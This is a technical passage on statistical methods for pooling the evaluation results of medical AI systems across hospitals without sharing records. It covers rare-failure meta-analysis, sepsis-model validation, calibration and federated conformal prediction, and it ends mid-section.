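Many studies also report $I^2$, the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences rather than chance. One common formula subtracts the degrees of freedom from $X^2$ and divides the result by $X^2$, which gives 91% for the six institutions and 0% without E. $I^2$ doesn't measure how large the differences are. In very large studies it approaches 100% even when the true values are close together, because almost no chance variation is left.

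The usual random-effects formulas don't work well when failures are rare. C and F observed no failures, so the standard formula gives them zero variance and infinite weight. Leaving them out doesn't solve the problem, because an institution that happens to find few failures also gets a small variance and so a large weight. Among the other four, E has 7.4% of the cases but would get only 0.6% of the weight in a fixed-effect average. That average would be 5.1 per 10,000, although the rate across the four institutions' combined cases is 8.9. Equal weights don't help much either, since an ordinary 95% interval around the mean of the six rates runs from −12 to 37 per 10,000.

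### Models that keep the zeros

One old remedy, the continuity correction, adds a fraction of a failure, often a half, to the count of each institution that found none. Shafeen, Al Qahtani and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C*, show how much this can distort a rare rate. They combined ten groups of children who had had a severe inflammatory illness after COVID-19. Of the 432 children whose hearts doctors examined at least six months later, 3 still had a weakened heart, and seven of the ten groups had none. Models with continuity corrections put the rate at 1.62% to 2.23%, but 3 in 432 is 0.69%. Adding half a case to each of the seven groups without one adds 3.5 cases to the 3 that doctors found.

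Shafeen and colleagues switched to a model that uses the counts directly and got 0.69%, with an interval of 0.22% to 2.13%. They disclosed that they made the switch after seeing how sensitive the planned analysis was. They also did not treat an $I^2$ of 0% as evidence that the groups were alike, because three cases provide little evidence about whether the groups differ.

Their logistic-normal model treats each count as binomial, like the number of heads in $n_k$ tosses of a biased coin, and lets the log-odds of failure, $\ln(\theta_k/(1-\theta_k))$, vary normally between institutions. The beta-binomial model also starts from binomial counts but draws the true rates from a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Mathes, Schulz and Kuss (2026), in *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization*, give its mean and variance, which can be written as

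$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(x_k) = n_k\,\mu(1-\mu)\,[1 + (n_k - 1)\rho], \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

The term in square brackets shows how much real differences between institutions increase the variance beyond chance. A record with no failures needs no correction in either model, because it enters the calculation as the probability of finding none in $n_k$ cases.

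Fitting the beta-binomial model to the six institutions by maximum likelihood gives α ≈ 0.47 and β ≈ 435, with a mean rate of about 11 per 10,000 and a median of about 4.6. According to the model, 95% of institutions have rates between almost zero and 56 per 10,000. This range, shown in the first table, is too narrow because it treats α and β as known. It also depends heavily on institution E. Without E, the best fit has the same rate at every institution.

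The fitted model also lets each institution improve its own estimate. The best estimate for institution $k$ is $(x_k + \alpha)/(n_k + \alpha + \beta)$, which pulls estimates from small samples toward the mean. C's estimated rate rises from 0 to 2.4 per 10,000, and E's falls from 60 to 45. Once the coordinator publishes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each participant can calculate its estimate privately.

Twelve failures are barely enough for such models. According to *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies*, logistic-normal models need at least about 10 events, as well as enough studies. The simulations in *Laplace approximation, penalized quasi-likelihood, and adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature* likewise produced poor estimates when there were too few events. Mathes and colleagues tested beta-binomial models on simulated comparisons of two treatments, and the models' 95% intervals contained the true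 effect about 90% to 97% of the time. But the event rates in those simulations were 1% to 5%, at least 16 times the joint rate in the example.

### One sepsis model in four health systems

A study of Epic's sepsis model shows how much results can differ in practice. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 of the model in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Each system analyzed its own records using the same definition of sepsis, and they combined only the results, without sharing patient data.

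| Health system | Encounters | With sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 1,345 | 0.82 | 14 | 0.13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) | 36,211 | 2,326 | 0.85 | 29 | 0.26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 1,880 | 0.90 | 37 | 0.25 |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 1,850 | 0.92 | 35 | 0.20 |

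The model ranked patients well everywhere, but its calibration differed between hospitals, so the same score corresponded to very different levels of risk. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Each health system had also tuned the model on its own past patients, so the study compared four versions of one product and can't show how the untuned model would have performed.

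MetroHealth had the best AUC, but only a fifth of its alerts were correct. Sepsis was rare there, at 1.8% of the encounters in the analysis compared with 6.4% at OHSU, so false alerts had far more chances to occur than correct ones. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at OHSU, with the same error rates, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. The coordinator should therefore collect separate error rates for patients with and without sepsis, because the share of correct alerts depends on both the model's accuracy and how common the disease is.

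Wong and colleagues offer several explanations for the differences. The model probably finds it easier to detect sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in the hospital. Michigan and OHSU, where the model performed worst, contributed only large referral hospitals with more complicated patients. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then, and these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory.

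### What a fifth system should expect

A hospital that is considering the model wants to know how well it would work there. The average AUC of the four systems, 0.87, doesn't answer that. A prediction interval does, by giving a range meant to contain the true value at a new, similar institution 95% of the time. If $m$ is the mean of $K$ results, $s$ their standard deviation and chance errors are negligible, the interval is

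$$m \pm t_{K-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{K}}$$

The 1 under the root accounts for the new institution's own difference from the mean, and the $1/K$ accounts for uncertainty about the mean. The multiplier $t_{K-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution because $s$ is itself an estimate. For four systems it is 3.18. With $m$ = 0.8725 and $s$ = 0.046, the interval runs from 0.71 to 1.04, which extends past the maximum possible AUC of 1.

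The usual remedy is to convert each AUC to its logit, $\ln(\text{AUC}/(1-\text{AUC}))$, calculate the interval on that scale and convert its ends back to AUCs. The four logits are 1.52, 1.73, 2.20 and 2.44, and the interval becomes 0.62 to 0.97, which ranges from poor to excellent performance. Mátrai and colleagues describe a more cautious convention that uses the $t$ distribution with $K-2$ degrees of freedom. The interval then runs from 0.48 to 0.98, which includes 0.5, the AUC of random guessing.

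More records from the same four systems would hardly help. The 95% confidence intervals for the individual AUCs are only about ±0.01, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from having seen only four institutions. The formula multiplies $s$ by 3.56 for four institutions, 2.37 for ten and 2.08 for thirty, and never by less than 1.96.

Two other studies provide a rough check on the interval. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 with the untuned model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found 0.89 with a locally trained version in 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Both results fall inside the interval, though this is weak evidence because the interval is so wide. Adding these two institutions to the other four changes the interval to 0.74 to 0.95, which is about 40% narrower. No number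 of extra patients at the first four could have narrowed it that much.

Even a correct method gives 95% coverage only on average. In one of Mátrai and colleagues' simulations with five studies, a method with the right average produced intervals that covered more than 99% of true values in 60% of runs. A few of its intervals covered only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%. Someone with a single interval from a handful of institutions can't tell how much it actually covers. *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies* notes that confidence intervals for the mean also tend to be too narrow when there are few studies, because $\tau$ is hard to estimate.

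The prediction interval stays wide even with many institutions if the differences between them are real. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies of various sepsis models. The average AUC was 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933, but the prediction interval ran from 0.660 to 0.983. Many of the studies reused the same public datasets, so they covered fewer than 34 separate patient populations. A coordinator has the same problem when several participants belong to one hospital group.

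### Case mix

Some differences between institutions' results come from case mix (the kinds of patients each one sees), even when the system works equally well for each kind of patient. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department and 0.92 for those the emergency department sent home. The second group made up 68% of encounters, and only 374 of its 135,163 visits involved sepsis. Most of these patients were easy to rank below those with sepsis, so including them raised the overall AUC.

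This may explain part of the gap in the four-system study. The median stay was about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with 22 hours at Michigan and 30 at OHSU. Wong and colleagues didn't report separate results for emergency patients and inpatients, so we can't tell how much of the gap this explains.

Differences in how institutions define an outcome can affect results as much as differences in their patients. When Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same scores and encounters, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, a spread almost as wide as the one between the four health systems.

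Standardization removes differences in case mix by estimating what each institution's result would be if all of them had the same patients. If $r_{kg}$ is the rate at institution $k$ in group $g$, and $W_g$ is that group's share of an agreed standard population, the standardized rate for institution $k$ is $\sum_g W_g\, r_{kg}$.

Tuttle and colleagues' results by age show how large the effect can be. Among patients without sepsis, the model wrongly flagged 0.8% of those under 34, 8.9% of those aged 34 to 69 and 32.2% of older patients. Suppose two hospitals have these same rates, but half the patients at the first are under 34 and a tenth are over 69, while these proportions are reversed at the second. The first would wrongly flag about 7% of patients without sepsis and the second about 20%. Standardizing both hospitals' results to the same age distribution would make the two figures identical.

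Twelve failures are too few to estimate a separate rate for every group at every institution. Indirect standardization instead needs only one rate per group, pooled across institutions, which secure aggregation can supply. Each institution applies these rates to its own patients to calculate its expected number of failures, then compares that with the number it found.

Suppose 1,600 of the 20,000 cases in the example were complex, and 8 of the 12 failures occurred in them. The other 4 failures occurred in the 18,400 routine cases. If 900 of E's 1,000 cases were complex, we would expect about 4.5 failures at E. E found 6, and chance would produce 6 or more 30% of the time, so case mix seems to explain E's high rate.

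But E's own failures helped raise the joint rate for complex cases. If all six occurred in complex cases, the other institutions had 2 failures in 700 complex cases and 4 in 18,300 routine ones. At those rates, E should expect only 2.6 failures, and the probability of 6 or more drops to about 5%. Each institution should therefore subtract its own cases from the joint figures before making the comparison.

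Standardization also has to use characteristics that the institutions record in the same way. If E's staff label more orders as complex than others would, the adjustment will make E's failure rate look lower than it should. A patient at E faces E's actual rate, whatever the reason for it, so the coordinator should publish both the raw and the standardized results.

### When pooling reverses a comparison

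Differences in case mix can make a better system look worse. Suppose the supplier releases a new version, and two hospitals switch at different times. Hospital G handles mostly routine cases and Hospital H mostly complex ones. The table gives invented results as failures / cases, with the rate per 10,000 in brackets.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital G | 20 / 20,000 (10) | 3 / 5,000 (6) |
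| Hospital H | 25 / 5,000 (50) | 80 / 20,000 (40) |
| Total | 45 / 25,000 (18) | 83 / 25,000 (33) |

The new version has a lower failure rate than the old one at both hospitals, but its combined rate is almost twice as high because it is used mostly at the hospital with harder cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Secure aggregation makes it more dangerous, since a coordinator who receives only the totals would see the misleading combined rates but not the rates at each hospital.

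The solution is to compare the versions within each hospital and then combine the comparisons. Let $a_k$ be the failures in $n_k$ cases with the new version at hospital $k$, $b_k$ the failures in $m_k$ cases with the old version, and $N_k = n_k + m_k$. The Mantel–Haenszel estimate of the ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{\sum_k a_k m_k / N_k}{\sum_k b_k n_k / N_k} = \frac{2.4 + 16}{4 + 20} \approx 0.77$$

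The new version therefore fails about 23% less often. Each hospital can calculate its own two terms, so the coordinator still needs only two masked sums. The method assumes that the ratio is the same at every hospital (a fixed-effect assumption).

The beta-binomial model can go wrong in the same way. Its standard form pools the results for each treatment separately across all studies, then compares the two. Mathes and colleagues developed a version that keeps each study's two groups together. In most of their simulations, the two versions gave similar answers. The results differed mainly when studies varied greatly in size, such as three with about 100 people and one with 1,000, and in those cases the new version gave more believable results. The standard form did better when the differences between studies were extreme.

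### Who joins

A prediction interval applies to institutions like those that took part, and participants are rarely a random sample. Participants need staff who can review cases, and they may be more confident about what a review would find. Suppose 100 hospitals use a system. The 30 with the best staffing have a failure rate of 4 per 10,000, and the other 70 have a rate of 10 per 10,000. If only the first 30 join, the joint estimate will be close to 4, with a reassuringly narrow interval, even though the average over all 100 is 8.2.

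The first version of Epic's sepsis model shows that results from a few chosen sites can be misleading. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected independent evaluations of Epic's prediction tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the sepsis model, based on three sites. The 11 sets of independent results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Differences in patient selection and definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. The 11 results are not a random sample either, since nine came from one study of networked hospitals and the other two from the University of Michigan.

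The four-system study of version 2 used data from nine hospitals. According to Wong and colleagues, organizations with 731 hospitals were using that version in August 2025. All four systems had the expertise to evaluate a model, and a small rural hospital may not resemble any of them.

The coordinator can reduce this bias by inviting a random sample of the institutions that use the system and paying for reviews at hospitals that can't afford them. It should also publish how many institutions declined. If participants and non-participants differ in known ways, such as size or location, the coordinator can give more weight to results from underrepresented kinds of institutions. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody has measured, such as how carefully staff check the system's output.

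### Regression without sharing records

Standardization becomes unwieldy when age, type of case and time of day all matter. Regression handles them together by estimating how much each changes the odds of failure. This normally requires all the records in one place, but several methods can recover almost the same estimates from summaries.

Jonker, Pazira and Coolen (2024), in *Bayesian Federated Inference for estimating Statistical Models*, propose one that needs a single round of communication. Each institution $k$ fits the regression to its own records and sends two things. One is its list of estimated coefficients, $\hat\theta_k$. The other is a matrix, $A_k$, that describes how sharply the fit worsens as the coefficients move away from those estimates. A sharp decline means that the data determine the coefficients precisely. When the prior distributions are nearly flat, the coordinator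 combines the results as

$$\hat\theta = \Big(\sum_k A_k\Big)^{-1} \sum_k A_k\,\hat\theta_k$$

This average gives each institution the most influence on the coefficients it can estimate best. A children's hospital, for example, would contribute little to the estimated effect of old age but a lot to other coefficients. With informative priors, the coordinator also has to correct $\sum_k A_k$ to avoid counting the prior once for every institution. Since both parts are sums, secure aggregation could hide each institution's contribution.

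A follow-up paper, *Bayesian Federated Inference for regression models based on non-shared multicenter data sets* (Jonker, Pazira and Coolen, 2024), extends the method to institutions that differ. The coordinator can give each institution its own baseline rate, let the effect of a variable differ between institutions, or group institutions by size or region. To check whether separate baselines are needed, the coordinator compares each institution's baseline with that of all the others and calculates an interval for the difference.

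In simulations with 300 people at four similar centers, the combined estimates were much closer to those from pooled records than an average weighted by sample size was. For the baseline, the mean squared difference was about 0.04, compared with 0.74 for the weighted average. With 1,200 people, both methods came very close to the pooled estimates.

Jonker and colleagues also show that ignoring real differences between institutions can distort the combined estimate. They used simulated data on stress among 1,000 nurses in 25 hospitals, where stress was higher in larger hospitals. When the model had one common baseline, the combined estimate of that baseline was 0.52, with a standard error of 0.04, while fitting the same model to the pooled records gave 0.33. The combined estimate was off by more than four of its standard errors. Allowing a separate baseline for small, medium and large hospitals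 almost eliminated the discrepancy.

The method is seriously limited when failures are rare. An institution with no failures, such as C or F, has no finite baseline estimate unless the prior supplies one, and the result then depends on the prior. A common rule of thumb is also to have at least 10 events per variable, so 12 failures would support only one variable.

If the variables are categories, such as age group and type of case, the institutions don't need an approximation. A table counting the failures and cases in each combination of categories contains everything that a regression with a common baseline would use, and secure aggregation can add up the institutions' tables exactly.

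## Calibrating scores and alarm thresholds together

Many AI systems score each output, and staff use the score to decide what to do. A busy pharmacist might double-check only the drug orders scored above 30% for risk of error. The pharmacist can't learn from a joint failure rate whether about 30% of those orders contain an error, or how many errors score lower and go unchecked. The answers can also differ between hospitals, as the sepsis model's alert thresholds did (14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory).

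Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that the predicted event occurs in about 20% of the cases scored 20%. Participants can check calibration together without showing each other any scores.

### Counting cases by score

Cormode and Markov propose a method that reduces calibration to adding up counts, which secure aggregation can already do. Each participant divides the range of scores into perhaps 1,024 narrow slices. Using cases with known outcomes, it counts the positives and negatives in each slice and masks the counts. The coordinator unmasks only the totals, then merges neighboring slices into a few buckets with about the same number of cases in each.

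The buckets hold equal numbers of cases because scores usually bunch together. If most orders score below 5%, equal-width buckets would put most cases in the first one. In Cormode and Markov's tests without noise, the error in the AUC was up to ten times smaller with buckets that held equal numbers of cases.

Suppose the six institutions check 10,000 new orders and find an error of some kind, mostly minor, in 1,000 of them. These invented totals use five buckets:

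| Model's score | Average score | Orders with an error | Correct orders | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2% | 1% | 20 | 1,980 | 1% |
| 2–5% | 3% | 40 | 1,960 | 2% |
| 5–12% | 8% | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| 12–30% | 20% | 240 | 1,760 | 12% |
| Over 30% | 50% | 600 | 1,400 | 30% |

The last column is the calibration map, which gives the probability of error that staff should assign to each score. An order in the top bucket has a 30% risk of error, although the model's average score there is 50%. To fill in the second column, participants also send the sum of the scores in each bucket.

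The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes how far the scores are off. With $p_i$ positive and $n_i$ negative cases in bucket $i$, an average score of $\bar s_i$, and $P$ and $N$ for all positive and negative cases, it is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{p_i + n_i}{P + N}\,\left|\frac{p_i}{p_i+n_i} - \bar s_i\right|$$

Each bucket here holds a fifth of the cases, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the five gaps (0, 1, 3, 8 and 20 percentage points), or 6.4 points. After recalibrating, participants should measure the remaining error on fresh cases, because recalibration sets the error on the original cases to zero.

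The same counts give the AUC, which normally requires comparing every positive case with every negative one, including pairs held by different hospitals. An order with an error scores higher than every correct order in the buckets below. Within a bucket the ranking is unknown, so the formula counts half of the pairs:

$$\text{AUC} \approx \frac{1}{PN}\sum_i p_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} n_j + \tfrac{1}{2}n_i\Big) = \frac{7{,}220{,}000}{9{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.80$$

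With five buckets, the true AUC could in theory be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.89 because of the unknown rankings. Cormode and Markov prove that with 50 buckets the error is at most 0.01 when positive and negative cases are equally common. The error is much smaller if the scores are spread smoothly. In their experiments, it was about $1/(3B^2)$ for $B$ buckets, or 0.00003 with 100 buckets.

The pharmacists can also use the table to choose a threshold. If they check every order that the model scores above 30%, they look at 2,000 orders and catch 600 of the 1,000 errors. If they lower the threshold to 12%, they catch 840 errors but have to check 4,000 orders, of which 21% contain an error. Recalibration doesn't improve this trade-off, because it changes the scores but not their ranking.

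### How accurate the joint calibration is

Cormode and Markov work out how the error shrinks as the number of cases, $M$, grows under secure aggregation without noise, secure aggregation with one shared noise term per count, and noise on every record. The table leaves out constant factors. In it, $h$ is the number of levels of detail at which participants count (halves of the score range, quarters and so on).

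| Quantity | No noise | One shared noise term | Noise on every record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, precision or recall at a threshold fixed in advance | 0 | $1/(\varepsilon M)$ | $1/(\varepsilon \sqrt{M})$ |
| The same at a threshold chosen later | $1/B$ | $1/(\varepsilon M)^{2/3}$ | $1/(\varepsilon^{2/3} M^{1/3})$ |
| AUC | $1/B^2$ | $(1/\varepsilon + 1/B)/M$ | $h/(\varepsilon \sqrt{M})$ |
| Expected calibration error | $1/M^{1/3}$ | $1/M^{1/3}$ | $1/(\varepsilon^{1/2} M^{1/4})$ |

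Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of positive cases that trigger an alert. The zero means the coordinator gets exactly the figure it would get from pooled records.

Calibration improves the most slowly as the number of cases, $M$, grows. If the scores are divided into $B$ buckets, wide buckets group scores that should have different probabilities, which causes an error of roughly $1/B$. Narrow buckets contain few cases, so chance causes an error of roughly $\sqrt{B/M}$. The two are equal when $B = M^{1/3}$, and the error is then about $1/M^{1/3}$. For 20,000 cases, that means about 27 buckets and an error of around 4 percentage points, though these estimates leave out a constant factor. Halving the error takes eight times as many cases. A shared noise term makes almost no difference, because the chance variation within each bucket is much larger than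 the noise.

The experiments used three synthetic datasets from the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, each with 600,000 to 1 million rows and about as many positive cases as negative ones. On two of them, the original scores were off by about 8 and 10 percentage points. Joint calibration reduced this to about 1 point, both without noise and with a shared noise term at ε = 1. With noise on every record, the error was 2 points or more, even though Cormode and Markov used the much weaker privacy setting of ε = 5, which allows one record to make a result 148 times as likely. On the third dataset, the original scores were fairly good, and calibrating them with noise on every record made them worse.

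### What this means for a few large institutions

Cormode and Markov had phones and similar devices in mind, and assume that each participant holds a single case. They recommend at least 10,000 participants when noise is added, or 100,000 when each record gets its own noise. Six hospitals don't need that many partners, because chance error depends on the total number of cases, and each hospital can add up its own cases before sending anything.

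The last column of the table is also too pessimistic for hospitals that add noise to their counts rather than to every record. At ε = 1, the combined noise from all six sites has a standard deviation of about 3.5 in each total. The count of 600 errors in the top bucket already varies by about 20 through chance, so the noise widens that bucket's interval by less than 2%. In the lowest bucket, which has only 20 errors, the noise widens the interval by about 27%.

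The small number of positive cases limits calibration more severely. With 12 serious failures in 20,000 cases, most of the 27 buckets would contain none. Even if 8 of the 12 fell in the top fifth of scores, the failure rate there could be anywhere from about 9 to 39 per 10,000. Participants therefore can't calibrate the risk of a serious failure, but they can calibrate a score for common errors and check whether serious failures also tend to score high.

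Fine slices also raise a privacy problem, since many of the totals will be 0 or 1. Cormode and Markov cite earlier research that recovered some of the underlying data from a published ROC curve, the graph of true against false alarms whose area is the AUC. The coordinator should therefore publish only the merged buckets, or participants can add noise to the slices.

Cormode and Markov count it as an advantage that the histogram is the same however cases are divided among participants. That helps in estimating the joint map, but the resulting map can be wrong at every hospital. Suppose half of the 2,000 orders in the top bucket come from hospitals where 15% of these orders contain an error, and half from hospitals where 45% do. The joint map gives 30% for both groups, which is 15 points off at every hospital, yet the joint ECE of the recalibrated scores is still zero.

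### Prediction sets and a joint threshold

When a system chooses among many answers, such as possible diagnoses, a doctor needs more than a calibrated probability for the top answer. Conformal prediction turns the model's scores into a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2023) extended the method to participants that do not share their data in *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification*.

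The method starts with a nonconformity score, which is high when the model did badly on a case. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. If the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 70%, the score is 0.3. A hospital with 99 past cases sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold, $\hat q$. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score would be at most $\hat q$. If $\hat q$ is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

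This works because the new patient's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the old ones, as long as the new patient comes from the same population (more precisely, the cases are exchangeable, so their order carries no information). The chance that it falls in the first 90 is therefore 90% however bad the model is, although a worse model produces longer lists.

With $K$ participants and $N$ cases in total, the coordinator needs the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+K)\rceil$-th smallest score of all, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. Lu and colleagues prove that the coverage is then

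$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(\text{the set contains the truth}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{K}{N+K}$$

The upper limit requires that no two scores are tied. Adding small random amounts to the scores can ensure this. For the six institutions' 20,000 cases and α = 10%, the threshold is the 18,006th smallest score, and the coverage is between 90% and 90.03%.

The theorem allows the participants' populations to differ in any way. It requires only that a new case comes from participant $k$ with probability $(n_k+1)/(N+K)$, roughly in proportion to its $n_k$ past cases, and that it resembles that participant's own past cases. The proof idea also explains the $K$. If $m_k$ of participant $k$'s scores are at or below the threshold, a new case there is covered with probability of at least about $m_k/(n_k+1)$. Averaged over the participants, this becomes

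$$\sum_k \frac{n_k+1}{N+K}\cdot\frac{m_k}{n_k+1} = \frac{\sum_k m_k}{N+K} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Each participant adds one place for the new case that might come from it, so there are $K$ extra places instead of one. The threshold has to be one of the $N$ real scores, so $K/(N+K)$ can't exceed α. Participants need an average of at least 9 cases each for 90% coverage, and at least 999 for 99.9%.

The condition is hard to meet when failures are rare. Suppose the six institutions want an alarm threshold that catches 90% of serious failures. They can set it using only the 12 known failures, so the highest catch rate the theorem can guarantee is 12/(12+6), or 67%, even if the alarm goes off for every score at or above the lowest of the 12. If the institutions could assume that failure scores follow the same distribution at every institution, the guarantee would rise to 12/13, or 92%.

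#### Finding the threshold without sharing scores

In Lu and colleagues' version, each participant sends a summary of its scores, called a T-Digest, instead of all the scores. A T-Digest groups neighboring scores and records each group's average and size, with the smallest groups at the extremes, where thresholds usually lie. The coordinator can merge these summaries to approximate the threshold. If the approximation is off by 1% in rank, coverage drops by at most about 1 percentage point. Alternatively, participants can count how many nonconformity scores fall in each of many narrow ranges and add the counts with secure aggregation, which hides each participant's counts from the coordinator.

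Simpler ways of setting a shared threshold can give the wrong coverage. Lu and colleagues divided 100 classes of images among 20 participants, five classes each, and set the threshold using only one participant's data. Coverage was correct for that participant's images but not across all participants' images. On photographs of skin conditions, averaging the participants' own thresholds also gave the wrong coverage at some settings.

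The length of the list can serve as an alarm. On the skin photographs, which show 114 conditions, the model's top answer was right 53% of the time overall, 77% of the time for the half of cases with the shortest lists, and 95% of the time for the fifth with the shortest lists. A clinic could send cases with long lists to a specialist, although the coverage theorem doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy for the rest.

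### When the average hides a bad site

The guarantee holds for the mixture of sites, not for each one. Suppose one hospital supplies 90% of the cases and its lists include the right diagnosis 93% of the time, while a second hospital supplies 10% and its lists include the right diagnosis only 63% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%, as promised. Doctors at the second hospital would get a list without the right diagnosis more than five times as often as doctors at the first, and nobody could see this difference from the joint result.

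Real models show the same pattern in milder form. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) applied a joint threshold to CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes. Overall coverage was 90.2%, but ranged from 85.6% to 93.6% across four overlapping groups of predicted classes.

Researchers have proposed several repairs, which differ mainly in what they assume about how the sites differ.

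### One number from each participant

*One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues, 2023) has each participant send only one of its own scores, for example the 90th smallest of 99. The coordinator then picks one of the scores it receives. With six participants, the third smallest would give average coverage of about 89.6% and the fourth smallest about 90.8%, so a coordinator aiming for at least 90% would choose the fourth or look for a better pair of ranks. For any pair of ranks, the coverage depends only on the number of participants and cases, so the participants can agree on the ranks before they look at any data.

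In tests on five datasets, this "quantile of quantiles" produced coverage and interval lengths close to those from pooled records. Averaging the participants' thresholds produced longer intervals than necessary. Each participant can strengthen privacy by randomizing its answer a little and aiming for a slightly higher score to compensate.

But the calculation assumes that scores follow the same distribution at every site, which is a stronger assumption than Lu and colleagues make. Humbert and colleagues prove a limit on how much coverage falls when sites differ, but calculating that limit requires knowing the distributions. Their method reduces communication but doesn't solve the problem of the second hospital.

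### Giving relevant cases more weight

Reweighting aims for the right coverage at one site by giving more weight to other sites' cases that resemble its own. It requires an assumption about how the sites differ. Under label shift, the frequency of each diagnosis varies between sites, but patients with a given diagnosis look alike everywhere. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (2023) addresses label shift. Under covariate shift, sites see different kinds of patients, but identical patients have the same chance of each diagnosis at every site. *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity* (Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for more general differences, and later researchers have tested it under covariate shift.

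For covariate shift, the weight of a case with characteristics $x$ is $w(x)$, the frequency of such cases at the target site divided by their frequency at the site that supplied the case. Suppose another hospital offers 1,000 cases, 900 from younger patients and 100 from older ones, and half of the target hospital's patients are older. Each younger patient's case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each older patient's case gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

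The result then depends heavily on the 100 older patients. The effective sample size shows how much information remains:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{2{,}778} = 360$$

The 1,000 borrowed cases are therefore worth about 360 of the target hospital's own. When the weights depend on more than age, participants have to estimate them, usually by jointly training a classifier to tell one site's patients from another's. A poor classifier will make the correction inaccurate.

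### Validity for each site

*Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier reweighting methods correct the average coverage but ignore the loss of effective sample size, which makes coverage less predictable. In the paper's method, each participant computes a weighted threshold for the target site, and the coordinator takes a weighted quantile of these thresholds, giving more weight to participants with larger effective samples. The coordinator chooses the quantiles by simulating how much coverage would vary with samples of those sizes.

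The comparison of the methods covered nine datasets, two of them synthetic, with artificial differences between 11 participants. Each participant had 100 cases for calibration, and the target coverage was 90%. The middle column gives the range of average coverage across the datasets. The last column gives the average distance from 90%, in percentage points, when the experiment was repeated with new calibration cases.

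| Method | Average coverage | Typical distance from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Local cases only | 89.2–89.8% | 2.5–2.7 |
| Quantile of quantiles (Humbert and colleagues) | 84.2–90.2% | 1.4–5.8 |
| Reweighting (Plassier and colleagues) | 85.2–92.3% | 1.3–6.5 |
| Personalized (Vejling and colleagues) | 90.3–92.0% | 1.6–2.9 |
| Personalized, one-shot | 88.2–90.3% | 1.4–2.8 |

The personalized method was the only one of these to reach 90% on every dataset. It came slightly closer to the target than local calibration on seven of the nine datasets. On a dataset of pupils' test results, for example, it was typically 1.7 points from the target, compared with 2.6 for local calibration. On the other two, an image dataset and a synthetic one, using cases from ten other participants did not improve the result.

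The full version also requires a message to every participant for each new patient, because the weights depend on the patient's characteristics. The one-shot version avoids most of this traffic but fell short of 90% on six datasets.

All the reweighting results here depend on covariate shift being the only difference between hospitals. Hospitals can easily violate that assumption. If one hospital records sepsis under a stricter definition, two identical patients can get different labels, and no weighting by age or blood pressure will correct for it. Vejling and colleagues' experiments created differences the method can handle, so the figures are probably better than real hospitals would get.

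### Guarantees for named groups

Participants can protect groups named in advance, such as children, night admissions or patients with kidney disease, instead of protecting each site. Wen and colleagues' method, GC-FCP, varies the threshold by group and guarantees the chosen coverage within each one, apart from a small loss due to compression. Groups may overlap, which makes the problem harder because a child admitted at night needs a threshold that works for both groups.

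Each participant sorts its cases by the exact combination of groups they belong to and sends one T-Digest per combination. For each new case, the coordinator then fits thresholds to all groups at once, using a regression that estimates quantiles instead of averages. Coverage in every group is at least

$$1-\alpha-\sin(\pi/\delta)$$

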